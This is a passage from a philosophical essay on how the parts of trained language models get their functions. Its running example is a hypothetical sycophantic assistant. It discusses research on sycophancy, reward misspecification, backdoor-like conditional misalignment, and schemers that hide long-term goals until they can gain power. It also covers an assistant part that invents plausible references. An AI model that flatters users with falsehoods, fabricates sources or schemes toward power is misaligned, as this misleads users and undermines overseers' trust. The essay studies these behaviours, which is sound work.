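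Grindrod agrees that pretraining does not make a model's inner states about the world. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. Such a model would presumably still predict the next token very well. But Grindrod thinks that a model's *words* can have meaning anyway, and he uses another part of Millikan's theory to show how.

For Millikan, words and grammatical forms are conventions that people keep copying because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. She calls the function they acquire this way a stabilizing function. A declarative sentence, for instance, has the function of giving the hearer a true belief, even when the hearer isn't convinced. The history of the sentence's form and words gives it this function, so the speaker needs no particular intention. An ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in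 sand has not used the words, because their function played no part in producing the marks. According to Grindrod, a language model's words belong to the family of copied words, since the model learned when to produce them from a long record of people using them for the purposes they serve.

Grindrod denies that the same holds for a simple program that picks each word using only the one before it, because such a shallow analysis probably misses why people used the word. But the simple program also produces "fire" after "forest" because people found that pair of words useful, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Grindrod does concede that the function explains a model's words differently from a person's, since in the model it works through a massive analysis of past usage.

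The claim that the diet cures migraine can therefore be false because of what its words mean, even if no part of the model has the function of tracking the truth about migraine. The sentence inherits the function of giving readers true beliefs from a long history of human use, but here it fails to do so. The agreement part has a much shorter history. If training kept it because it detected opinions that raters wanted confirmed, its signal was accurate when it helped produce the false sentence.

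## The view that designers and users fix the function

The company that built the assistant wanted accurate answers. If asked what the assistant is for, its staff would say answering questions, and few would mention confirming what raters already believe. We usually decide what a tool is for by what its makers and users intend. A thermometer is for measuring temperature because people make and buy it for that purpose. A language model is also a product, so perhaps its functions come from people's intentions, regardless of what training rewarded.

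An intended effect may never have happened, while a selected effect is something that earlier things of the same kind actually did. For example, inventors have built many machines whose purpose is perpetual motion, although none has achieved it.

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* extends the intention view to systems that work out their own intermediate steps. Her example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health and, when it is uncertain, overestimates the risk of self-harm. It errs in this direction because its designers want people to seek help. The program's workings alone would not explain this. Popa holds that any goals such a system sets itself are sub-goals of its designers' goals. She says the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce, whose offspring we would explain by the aims of the research project.

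That last claim seems too strong. If the organisms bred for a long time without supervision, a trait could spread because it helped them breed, even if it did nothing for the project. It would have a selected effect that nobody intended. The agreement part is similar, since training strengthened it for an effect that the designers didn't want.

### Inheriting a function from a plan

In Millikan's theory, a thing can inherit a derived proper function from whatever produced it, so this kind of function might connect the designers' wish for accuracy to the agreement part.

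Roloff explains the inheritance with the honeybee's dance. The mechanism that produces the dance has a relational function: to make a dance that corresponds to wherever the bee found nectar. This sends other bees to the nectar, and so brings nectar in. If the nectar is to the southeast, the mechanism's function for the moment is to produce one particular dance, perhaps one that no bee has ever performed. That dance inherits the effects later in the chain, sending bees southeast and bringing in nectar.

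On Roloff's definition, a thing inherits an effect as its function if three conditions hold. The thing's producer must have the functions of making the thing and of bringing about the effect. The producer must bring about the effect *by* making the thing. And it must have made the thing in roughly the way that normally explains how it succeeds.

Tools fit this pattern if the human capacity for planning also has a relational function, which is to bring about whatever we plan. A plan to build an accurate assistant would then have the function of producing one, and the assistant would inherit the function of answering accurately. The perpetual-motion machine would get its function the same way. These functions would depend on the selection history of the planners, whose ancestors did well by making plans and carrying them out.

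The agreement part may not meet the third condition. The company's plan relied on people rating accurate answers highly, but the part grew partly because they sometimes rated agreeable falsehoods highly instead. The assistant as a whole can still inherit the function of answering accurately if most of its training went as planned. It is doubtful that the part can. The definition doesn't settle this because it doesn't specify how closely production has to follow the normal course.

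The part could also inherit a function from the training procedure, which people keep because it makes models fit whatever examples they supply. If those examples are ratings that favour agreement, the part would inherit the function of favouring agreement. The same part could therefore have this function as well as the function of accuracy, which it would inherit from the plan.

### Parts that nobody planned

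In 2024 the philosopher Hurshman argued that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, summarises Hurshman's argument that intentions could give a part a function only if the engineers had beliefs about how the part works, and that they have no such beliefs. An engineer who puts a timer in a car engine knows what she wants the timer to do. But neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and researchers typically don't know how their models perform a task. The assistant's developers could not have intended the agreement part to do anything when they began fine-tuning, because they did not know it would exist.

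The argument doesn't apply to everything in a chatbot. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes two ways developers bring a model's output into line with what people want: training on human ratings, and explicit guardrails that stop the model from producing, for example, racist content. An engineer who writes a filter knows what it is for. Engineers can also learn what a part produced by training does. If researchers find the agreement part and the company, knowing what it does, leaves it in because users like it, the company then has the beliefs that Hurshman requires.

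*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that a component can get its function from people's intentions for the whole system, even if nobody knows that the component exists. A system has the *deployment function* of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if training scored only its next-token predictions. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

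The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Water and rock reacted to form minerals in the concrete, and these minerals formed plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of such structures, but they wanted the concrete to survive in the sea. On the deployment view, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates.

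The example doesn't clearly separate deployment functions from selected effects. Roman builders may have kept to a recipe because their earlier harbour walls had lasted. If so, the plates help to explain why people went on making this concrete, and forming them is also a selected effect of the minerals. The two views differ over the first batch. According to Roloff, a trait has no selected-effects function when it first occurs, unless it derives one from its producer. On the deployment view, the minerals in the first wall were for forming plates as soon as someone wanted the wall to last. But if the first builders merely happened to use the right ingredients, forming plates would look more like luck than a function. A pretrained model that a company immediately uses to answer questions is like the first batch.

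### What interpretability researchers want to explain

The case for deployment functions rests on three requirements for any account of functions meant to settle what a model's inner states represent.

The first requirement is that doing something badly must differ from merely doing something else. Cummins's approach has difficulty with this because it counts every causal role as a function. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of neurons, which generate both electrical signals and heat. If every causal role is a function, producing heat is as much a function of neurons as signalling. Deployment functions avoid this problem because people's purposes determine what the whole system is supposed to do, and a part malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution. The second requirement is that a state can be wrong about something. This is possible if the state's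 function is to carry certain information and it fails to do so.

Selected effects meet both of these requirements. The third requirement is that functions should help to explain what researchers want to explain, and deployment functions are supposed to do this better. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, mostly want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and make models more useful. For these purposes they need to know how a part affects the tasks that people now use the model for, which may differ from what training rewarded.

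People's purposes also give us a reason to say that Egan's adding device fails when it gives 99 as the sum of 57 and 43. If someone bought the device as a calculator, it is supposed to add, however it came about.

It is unclear whether parts can malfunction on this view. The definition gives a part a function if it *contributes* to the system's function, so a part that has stopped contributing seems to lose its function, as a heart that cannot pump does on Wright's formula. A defender can appeal to what the part usually does, or to what it does in other copies of the same model. This explains how a part can malfunction in a copy running on a faulty chip. But if a part was meant to store facts about medicines and never did so in any copy, there is no usual contribution to compare it with.

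The definition also brings back the complex-causal-role problem. A part that does store facts about medicines may help the assistant answer accurately by recognising a medicine's name, recalling a fact about it and making the right words more likely. The part contributes in each of these ways, but people's intentions determine only the final effect, which is an accurate answer. We still need something like Neander's preference for proximal effects to say which of the earlier effects is the function.

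### Whose purpose counts

A system can have several deployment functions that conflict. Suppose the company designed the assistant to answer accurately, a publisher of diet books put it on a website to attract customers, and the user with migraine wanted reassurance. The assistant then has the functions of informing, selling and reassuring. When the agreement part led the assistant to endorse the diet, it contributed to selling and reassuring but worked against informing.

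Designers are often hard to separate from everyone else, which complicates a view that counts only designers' purposes. *Doing Things with Things* observes that designers may ask users for input or makers for advice, and that users and makers may even demand a say. A theory based on designers' intentions must therefore explain what it is for a group to intend something. Within the assistant's company, for example, some staff may have wanted accurate answers while others wanted customers to come back.

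Counting every use as a function gives a model too many functions. If someone uses the assistant to pick winning lottery numbers, doing so becomes one of its deployment functions, and it malfunctions whenever the numbers lose. We could instead count a purpose as a function only if it shaped the model. A medical chatbot would then have the function of diagnosing rashes if its makers built it to do that, but a model trained only to predict text would not acquire that function when someone asked it about a rash. This condition excludes the lottery example, but it also excludes what deployment functions were supposed to cover, which is uses that training did not aim at.

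Functions that depend on current use can also change suddenly. If the company moves the assistant into a role-playing game where characters are supposed to agree with the player, the agreement part acquires a new function without any change to the weights. This is normal for tools, since a brick becomes a doorstop when someone uses it as one. It is more awkward when functions are supposed to determine what inner states represent, because we describe those states as representing things partly to explain the model's behaviour, and the model still gives the same answers to the same prompts.

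A dishwasher also has a function of this kind, so having one does not give a system a mind. *Machine Intentions* reports the sceptics' worry that a robot cannot act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose. On this view, what a Mars rover does merely extends the roboticist's agency. Popa is less sceptical and allows that AI systems may have a minimal kind of agency, though with goals that people set. Derived functions do not give a system a mind either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if Grindrod is right to apply Millikan's theory to language models, this leaves open whether the models do anything intentionally.

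### Parts that work against the intended use

Some parts may serve no one's purposes. Suppose fine-tuning gave the assistant a part that makes it invent a plausible reference whenever a user asks for a source, because raters who didn't look the references up gave these answers high scores. The company and its users want real references, so on this view the part contributes to no deployment function and has no function of its own, like an air bubble that weakens a concrete wall.

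But unlike an air bubble, which is there by accident, this part is there because responding to requests for sources repeatedly earned high scores. On the selected-effects theory, it has a function and performs it well, which explains why it is so reliable. On the deployment view, only the assistant as a whole is failing.

This weakens the argument from what researchers want to explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes detecting unsafe or unethical behaviour among the field's applications, and the parts that cause such behaviour often do nothing for the intended use. If a part needs a function to represent anything, a researcher could not say that the invented-reference part represents a request for a source, although saying so would help to predict when the assistant will invent one. A defender could reply that the researcher can describe what activates the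 part without calling it a representation. But the same kind of description would then be enough for the helpful parts, and it would be unclear what deployment functions add.

When the whole assistant fails, this also raises the question of whether software can malfunction at all. *On malfunctioning software* (2015) distinguishes a dysfunction, in which a thing doesn't do what it is supposed to, from a misfunction, in which it may do so but also has unwanted effects. It argues that a program, as opposed to a particular copy of it, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot be dysfunctional. By this standard, an assistant that answers well but sometimes invents references is misfunctioning.

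de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, examine a related claim, that any software failure not caused by hardware is really a design error. They find that it depends on two assumptions about software and its creators, one of which they call "complete control". Trained networks clearly don't meet that assumption, because developers choose the examples and the scoring rule while gradient descent sets the weights. The company may have made a mistake in choosing raters who didn't look up references, but nobody designed the part that invents them.

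### How intentions enter the selection history

Designers choose the training text, the raters and the scoring rule, so what they want can influence what training selects for. The influence is stronger through some of these choices than others.

Suppose two companies pretrain identical networks on the same medical texts in the same order, but one chose the texts because they are accurate and the other because they were cheap. The two models end up with the same weights, and every correction during training depended only on the words in the texts. So training selected for the same effects in both. The first company's wish for accuracy did not make accuracy a selected effect, because it influenced only the choice of texts. An intention theorist could still say that the first model is for giving accurate information and the second is not.

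In fine-tuning, whether an answer does what designers intended can directly affect its score. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that fine-tuning tends to select against inappropriate answers *because* they are inappropriate, while pretraining would favour an inappropriate continuation if it were the most probable one. This is convincing for rudeness or irrelevance, which raters can see. For medical accuracy, the argument's strength depends on how often raters check the answers and how the results affect the score.

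Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false opinion which the rater shares, and that the model can tell it is false. A rater who checks the claim gives 1 point to an answer that corrects the user and nothing to one that agrees. A rater who doesn't check does the reverse. The designers can change how many answers the raters check, or take points away when a checker catches a falsehood:

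| Share of answers checked | Points for a caught falsehood | Average score for agreeing | Average score for correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% | −3 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

If raters check a share c of the answers and deduct k points for each falsehood they catch, correcting earns more than agreeing when c > (1 − c) − kc, which simplifies to c > 1/(2 + k). Raters have to check more than half of the answers if there is no penalty, but only more than a fifth if the penalty is 3 points.

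The designers may want accuracy equally in all three rows, but in the first, training favours agreeing with a falsehood. In the other two, it favours correcting the user, and correcting false opinions becomes a selected effect of whatever part does it. The designers' intention explains why the rule rewards corrections, but the part gets its selected-effects function only from having raised the score by making them.

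Designers can also select directly among finished models. Suppose the company fine-tunes five versions of the assistant, tests them on medical questions whose answers it knows, and releases the most accurate. The five versions are real rivals, which a single run of gradient descent seems to lack. The released version is in use because it answered more accurately than the others, so accuracy on those questions is both what the company intended and what it selected the model for. But the company selected among whole models, so the selection gives a function only to the parts that made a difference to the test results. If all five versions contained the same agreement part and none of the test questions stated an opinion, the company did not select for or against that part.

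## What experiments on trained models can show about what was selected

Training may have kept the assistant's agreement part because it detected stated opinions, which is the proxy, or because it detected correct ones, which is what the designers hoped for. The easiest experiment is to give the finished assistant false opinions and see whether it agrees, but this only shows what the part responds to now. Similarly, a laboratory frog would snap at pellets regardless of why its detector was selected in its ancestors. To show what was selected, an experiment has to change the training or examine records of it.

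### Pulling two features apart

Machine-learning researchers have also met the co-extension problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described how models with equal scores on the usual tests can behave differently in stress tests. The usual test examples resemble the training examples, so features that always occur together in training tend to occur together in those tests too, and one can't tell from the scores which feature a model relies on.

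In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Such training can produce a mouse that heads for the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. They proved that training for the highest average reward can't rule this out if the mazes that would expose it are rare enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in 200, and training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training could stop with that mouse. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a corner-seeking mouse.

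Their alternative is to keep training on whichever mazes make the mouse fall furthest short of the best possible reward. If the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, these are mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In their experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice. The alternative methods did so less often, but still sometimes did.

The best way to find out what training selected for is to train once with two features together and again with them apart, or with the reward attached to only one of them, while keeping everything else the same. For example, if an agent trained in mazes learns to seek the corner, but a second agent trained with the cheese in varied places does not, corner-seeking survived the first training because going to the corner so rarely meant missing the cheese.

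In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the design to a language model that scored restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In one set of training data, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. On reviews with the opposite pattern, the model trained on this data was less accurate than a model trained on data without the pattern, so training had strengthened a response to ambience itself.

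Another of their experiments closely resembles the agreeable assistant. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B Instruct, on 1,000 exchanges in which a user suggests the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example 32 for 192 and 160. The assistant's reply praises the user, confirms the suggestion and works through the steps. The user was always right, so agreeing never conflicted with being accurate. After training, the model also tended to agree with users who were wrong.

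Retraining produces a different network with its own history, so it shows what would have happened with different training, but not directly why the first network has the part. Artiga's criticism of the red-triangle argument helps to show this limitation. Developers can get closer to explaining why the part is there by using copies of the model saved partway through training. They can show one copy some examples in which the user was right and others in which the user was wrong, and calculate how much each kind strengthens the part. This changes one property of the examples while keeping the part the same, as Sober's test requires.

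If the original training included both users who were right and users who were wrong, and both strengthened the part equally, then whether the user was right made no difference to the part's selection. But if every user in training was right, as in the maths data, the calculation for wrong users describes corrections that never happened. The record then contains only the strength of each signal, and that isn't enough to determine what the part is for, as in the two-weight calculation.

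### The same answers with a different instruction

Another method changes only the instructions that come with the training answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used maths questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on these answers learned both habits and kept them in unrelated conversations. The researchers then trained another copy on the same answers but put "You always speak in Spanish" before each question. When tested without that instruction, the second copy almost never used Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

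Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the habit less surprising. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the loss on that word from 4.61 to 0.05, so training with it puts little pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out a habit before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning that habit. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews but only 0.57 for agreement with users.

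The instruction has to describe the right habit, and sometimes its wording matters too. Telling the Gemma model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong users, but telling it to "respond" as if the solution was correct worked much less well. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce agreement. Agreement and praise had always occurred together in the training answers. Since the experiment could still weaken one without the other, the model had learned them at least partly as separate habits.

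These results are evidence against inferring a part's function from the scoring rule and the training answers alone. The two runs on Spanish answers used the same scoring rule and training answers, but training strengthened different habits because the model could already produce one of them when asked. What training selects for therefore depends on the state of the network as well as on what gets rewarded.

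A habit that seems to be missing may also have survived with a narrower trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight copies of GPT-4.1 that learned to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training on insecure code without such an instruction can make a model misbehave much more widely. The eight copies still misbehaved under some other instructions, including a harmless one. According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), restoring the training instruction or a close paraphrase can also bring the behaviour back. So a test that finds no misbehaviour in ordinary conversation doesn't show that training built no part that produces it, because that part's function may be to respond to something else.

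### When agreement appears

What training rewarded the agreement part for depends on when the part appeared. Researchers call the tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*, and many of them blame it on training with human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. Between pretraining and preference training, these models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers. These are the results for one of them, OLMo 3 7B, in per cent:

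| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

In tests of three models on three measures, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the agreement in these models was therefore already present while they were being trained to predict tokens. On the training-objective view, much of what produces it is for predicting text in which people agree with each other or assistants agree with users.

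The last column covers OLMo 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for answers that can be checked. Siding with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, though such rewards would not obviously favour it. The rise may be a side effect, like the heart's thumping. The table can't confirm this, because it shows when the behaviour grew but not why.

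In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 models at various stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been pretrained deferred to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and deferred more when it came from a professor than from someone unreliable. But these models largely kept their answers when the user objected afterwards without giving a reason, while models with further training often changed theirs.

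This seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where the pretrained model gave up correct answers most often. One likely reason is that users in that test escalated their objections with arguments and citations, while users in the other study only said they doubted the answer. The two studies also graded the answers differently.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2, while a more confident model gives them 0.9 and 0.05. The right answer's lead, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is 1.10 for the first model and 2.89 for the second. If a user's claim reduces both leads by 1.5, only the first model switches to the wrong answer, although the claim moved both models equally. So a stage of training can make a model change its answers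 less often just by making it more confident, without weakening the part that responds to opinions.

### Agreement and reward

Preference training does increase agreement under some conditions, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out for an idealised version of the process. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The change in the rate of agreement is

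change = Cov(agreement, weight) / average weight

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together across the answers the model gives before this training. Suppose the model agrees with false opinions 30% of the time, and the average weight is 2 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2 − 1) = 0.21 and the average weight is 1.3, so agreement rises by 0.21 / 1.3 ≈ 0.16, to 46%. If corrections had the higher weight, agreement would fall. The formula also implies that a model that almost never agrees with false opinions will hardly change, since there is little agreement for the reward to amplify. So it is unsurprising that preference training raised agreement in only some of the cases that Yang and colleagues examined.

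The formula has the same form as the equation George Price published in 1970 for how selection changes a trait in a population. This is a good reason to treat preference training as a kind of selection, but it also limits what the measurement can show, because a covariance reflects selection *of* a trait as well as selection *for* it. If raters reward politeness and polite answers agree more often, agreement will rise even if no rater cares about it. To tell whether raters reward agreement itself, researchers would have to compare answers that are equally polite, or change the reward so that it no longer favors politeness.

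### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

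This is a real counterpart of the made-up assistant. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but training reinforced whatever earned thumbs-ups. OpenAI also selected the model as a whole for a similar reason, launching it because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Tests before the launch had looked good, but none of those that decided it measured sycophancy.

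OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about selection than the controlled experiments. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal contributed, but the account includes no such comparison.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

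If the developers no longer had the scoring rule, someone might try to work it out from the model's behaviour. A result that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 limits how far this can succeed. Suppose that a reward depends on moving from one state to the next, and that each later step counts for a little less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Give every state any number Φ, with zero for the state in which everything ends, and change the reward like this:

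new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

The best ways of behaving stay exactly the same. To see why, take a conversation in which the assistant either agrees with a false opinion or corrects it, and then the conversation ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 20 for the state in which the user has just heard agreement and 0 for every other state:

| | Old reward for the answer | Old reward at the end | New reward for the answer | New reward at the end | Old total | New total |
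|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0 | 5 | 18 | −15 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Correct | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The new rule gives a large reward for agreement and then takes it back, because each step subtracts for leaving a state what the previous step added for reaching it. A path's total reward under the two rules can therefore differ only by the Φ of its starting state, which is the same for every path that begins there. An assistant that behaves optimally will correct the user under either rule, so its behaviour can't reveal which rule trained it.

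Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that this holds in every environment, so testing such an assistant in new situations wouldn't help. They also describe pairs of rewards that new situations could distinguish. For example, if an action can lead to two outcomes, we can raise the reward for one and lower it for the other so that the average stays the same. A test in which the outcomes have different odds might distinguish the new rewards from the original ones.

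Neither result limits what the training record contains. Developers who kept the scoring program can see in it that the rule gave a reward of 18 for agreeing. Ng, Harada and Russell's result also applies only to the best possible behaviour, which real models only approach. Under the new rule, a network might well develop a habit of agreeing before it learned about the penalty that follows, and copies saved during training would show this.

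### Several motives, one history

Even a complete record of what training rewarded may leave it open why a model did the rewarded thing. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to predict the motives of AI systems. It starts from cognitive patterns, meaning arrangements inside a system that drive its actions, and looks for those whose actions during training do most to get them selected. According to a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, at least three kinds of pattern do this equally well:

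- **Fitness-seekers** aim at being selected, or at something close to it, such as the reward.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, and aim at being selected because this will later give them the power to pursue it.
- **Kludges** aim at a collection of proxies that happened to earn rewards in training, such as saying flattering things to the user.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge built around flattery would all agree with the raters, and training would strengthen them for the same effect. If being selected for an effect is enough to make it a function, all three also have the same function, so we can't infer the motive from the function. They would behave differently after training. If someone told the assistant that its next rater preferred corrections, the fitness-seeker would start correcting people, while the kludge might go on agreeing. The schemer might behave like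 the fitness-seeker until it had a chance to gain power.

A test of this kind can separate some motives in a finished model, but it doesn't change the training history. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also warns that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives, which may matter more than selection. This is not much of a concern for the agreement part because it is so simple. It resembles a fragment of a kludge, since it responds to an opinion in the prompt and doesn't need to represent rewards or the future.

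### Testing each link

Imagine that the company has every saved copy, every rating and enough money to repeat the fine-tuning as often as it likes. It changes one thing at a time and checks whether the part still grows. If the account of the part's history so far is right, the results will look like this:

| Change to the training | Does the part grow? |
|---|---|
| The part's signal no longer affects the choice of words | No |
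| Agreeing answers score no better than others | No |
| The scores no longer change the weights | No |
| A program gives agreeing answers the same high scores, and no rater reads them | Yes |

Each of the first three changes breaks a link that the part needed to grow. The last shows that pleasing a rater mattered only because it raised the score. This doesn't rule out pleasing raters as the part's function, because the same kind of experiment is possible with the antelopes. If a farmer kept the herd in the lowlands and gave extra food to the animals that took up the most oxygen, the gene for the new haemoglobin would spread without any mountain pasture. But in the actual history, the gene spread because the antelopes reached the pasture.

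Experiments can therefore rule out candidates that played no part in the selection, such as a correctness signal that the network never computed, but they can't be used to choose among the links that did. Neander's preference for the nearest effect and Goldstein and Levinstein's appeal to the loss are both compatible with every result in the table.

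## Whether one description must be right, and what each implies about a model's purposes

If experiments can't show which link in the causal chain is a part's function, there may be no further question to answer. Some philosophers think a part can have all of these functions at once.

### Stretching and squeezing the description

Fagerberg and Garson, who reject this view, call it pluralist because it counts every effect in the chain as a function, and contextualist because the function we mention depends on what we want to explain. On this view, a heart specialist who says that the heart is for pumping and a lung specialist who says that it is for bringing nutrients to cells are equally right. Papineau compared the chain to a concertina, which a speaker can squeeze down to the nearest effect or stretch out as far as the animal's survival. Goode and Griffiths called this "a genuine indeterminacy,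 but a harmless one", and thought that descriptions at different levels could all be correct.

Daniel Dennett defended a similar view in the 1980s with the example of a drinks machine moved from the United States to Panama. Its coin detector used to accept American quarters and now accepts a matching Panamanian coin. If the new owner keeps the machine because it accepts the local coin, then detecting that coin is now the detector's purpose, and Dennett thought that no hidden fact settles exactly when the purpose changed. He thought the products of natural selection likewise come with no authoritative statement of what they are really for.

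Bergman develops an argument for pluralism that Papineau had sketched. Philosophers disagree even about what content a correct theory should assign to the frog's inner state. Flies or food seem right if we ask which description makes best sense of the frog's behaviour, while small, dark, moving things seem right if we ask what the frog can tell apart. Yet nobody thinks the state is about helicopters. Bergman thinks the best explanation for such wide disagreement within such narrow limits is that the state has several contents, and different philosophers have noticed different ones. This is suggestive, but people can also disagree within narrow limits when one of them is right, as witnesses to a car crash often do.

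Without limits on which functions a part can have, no part could ever fail. The agreement part might be for detecting stated opinions or opinions the rater holds, but it isn't for detecting rain, no matter how often it rained during training.

Some states also allow a narrower range of descriptions than others. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore any speck that follows the pop of a BB gun. If its inner state were about specks, we would have to say that the frog had learned to overlook things it should report, when in fact it has become better at finding food. The more ways an animal can reach a state, and the more uses it has for that state, the fewer descriptions fit all of them.

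The agreement part is more like an ordinary frog's detector, with one kind of trigger and one kind of result. Suppose another part inferred what the user believes from their questions, tone and earlier messages, and helped choose explanations and examples as well as words of agreement. That part would be much harder to describe as a detector of particular phrases.

### Two tests for an indeterminate theory

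Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, proposes two tests for a theory that allows one state to have several contents. The theory must let contents play the roles we expect of them and account for the contents people actually ascribe.

Bergman lists three jobs that a state's content does. It sets a standard that the state can fail to meet, makes sense of the behaviour that the state produces, and identifies what the state is a sign of. To account for the first, he replaces a single standard with a "mosaic" of them. When a frog snaps at a fly, its state meets the standards for both specks and insects. When it snaps at a pellet, its state meets only the standard for specks, so the state is correct in one respect and incorrect in another.

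Several descriptions may do better than one at capturing both what a part's activity indicates and why its response makes sense. In the made-up training history, the agreement part was active 100 times, always because the prompt stated an opinion, and the rater held that opinion 85 times. The part's activity was therefore a better sign of a stated opinion (100 out of 100) than of an opinion the rater held (85 out of 100). But agreeing makes more sense as a response to an opinion the rater held, because it then succeeded every time, compared with 85 times out of 100 for stated opinions in general. Giving only one of these descriptions leaves out something that explains why the part is there.

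On the second test, the theory easily explains why Neander and Millikan ascribe different contents to the frog's state, since the state has both. The theory has more difficulty explaining why almost everyone, including scientists, ascribes only one. Bergman borrows Egan's idea that a single content is a convenient shorthand, suited to what someone is trying to explain. Unlike Egan, he thinks it is shorthand for something real.

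Bergman leaves one problem open. His simple version of the theory also counts the image on the frog's retina among the contents of the frog's state, which hardly anyone accepts. The equivalent in a network would be the pattern of numbers that earlier layers send to the agreement part. He also once supported his view by comparing the indeterminacy to vague words such as "bald", which are useful despite having no exact boundary. He now thinks vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, so his case depends mainly on the two tests.

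### Working and failing at once

Fagerberg and Garson deny that the indeterminacy is harmless. If all the effects in the chain are functions, then a male glow-worm whose eyes respond normally to light, but who can't find a mate near street lamps, "both is and isn't functioning as it should."

They think this undermines one of the main reasons for talking about dysfunction. Matthewson and Griffiths wanted a biological test for disease so that doctors couldn't simply declare people ill, as Soviet psychiatrists did when they diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". If doctors can choose which effect to call the function, the test no longer prevents this.

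A pluralist can reply that the glow-worm's eyes can meet one standard and fail another without contradiction. They respond to light as they should but fail to lead him to a mate, just as a runner can be fast for her age but slow for her team. Our interests determine which standard we ask about, but the history of selection determines which standards exist, and the facts determine whether the part meets them.

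This removes the contradiction but not the worry about psychiatrists. Selection probably favoured some of our mental abilities partly because they kept people on good terms with their group. A doctor who could choose any effect in the chain might then truthfully say that a dissident's mind is failing at one of its functions. To prevent this, the pluralist needs a rule about which failures count as faults, and Neander's preference for the most proximal effect would be enough.

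### Three cases

Whether the choice of description is harmless also depends on whether it changes our verdict when something goes wrong. Consider three cases involving the assistant:

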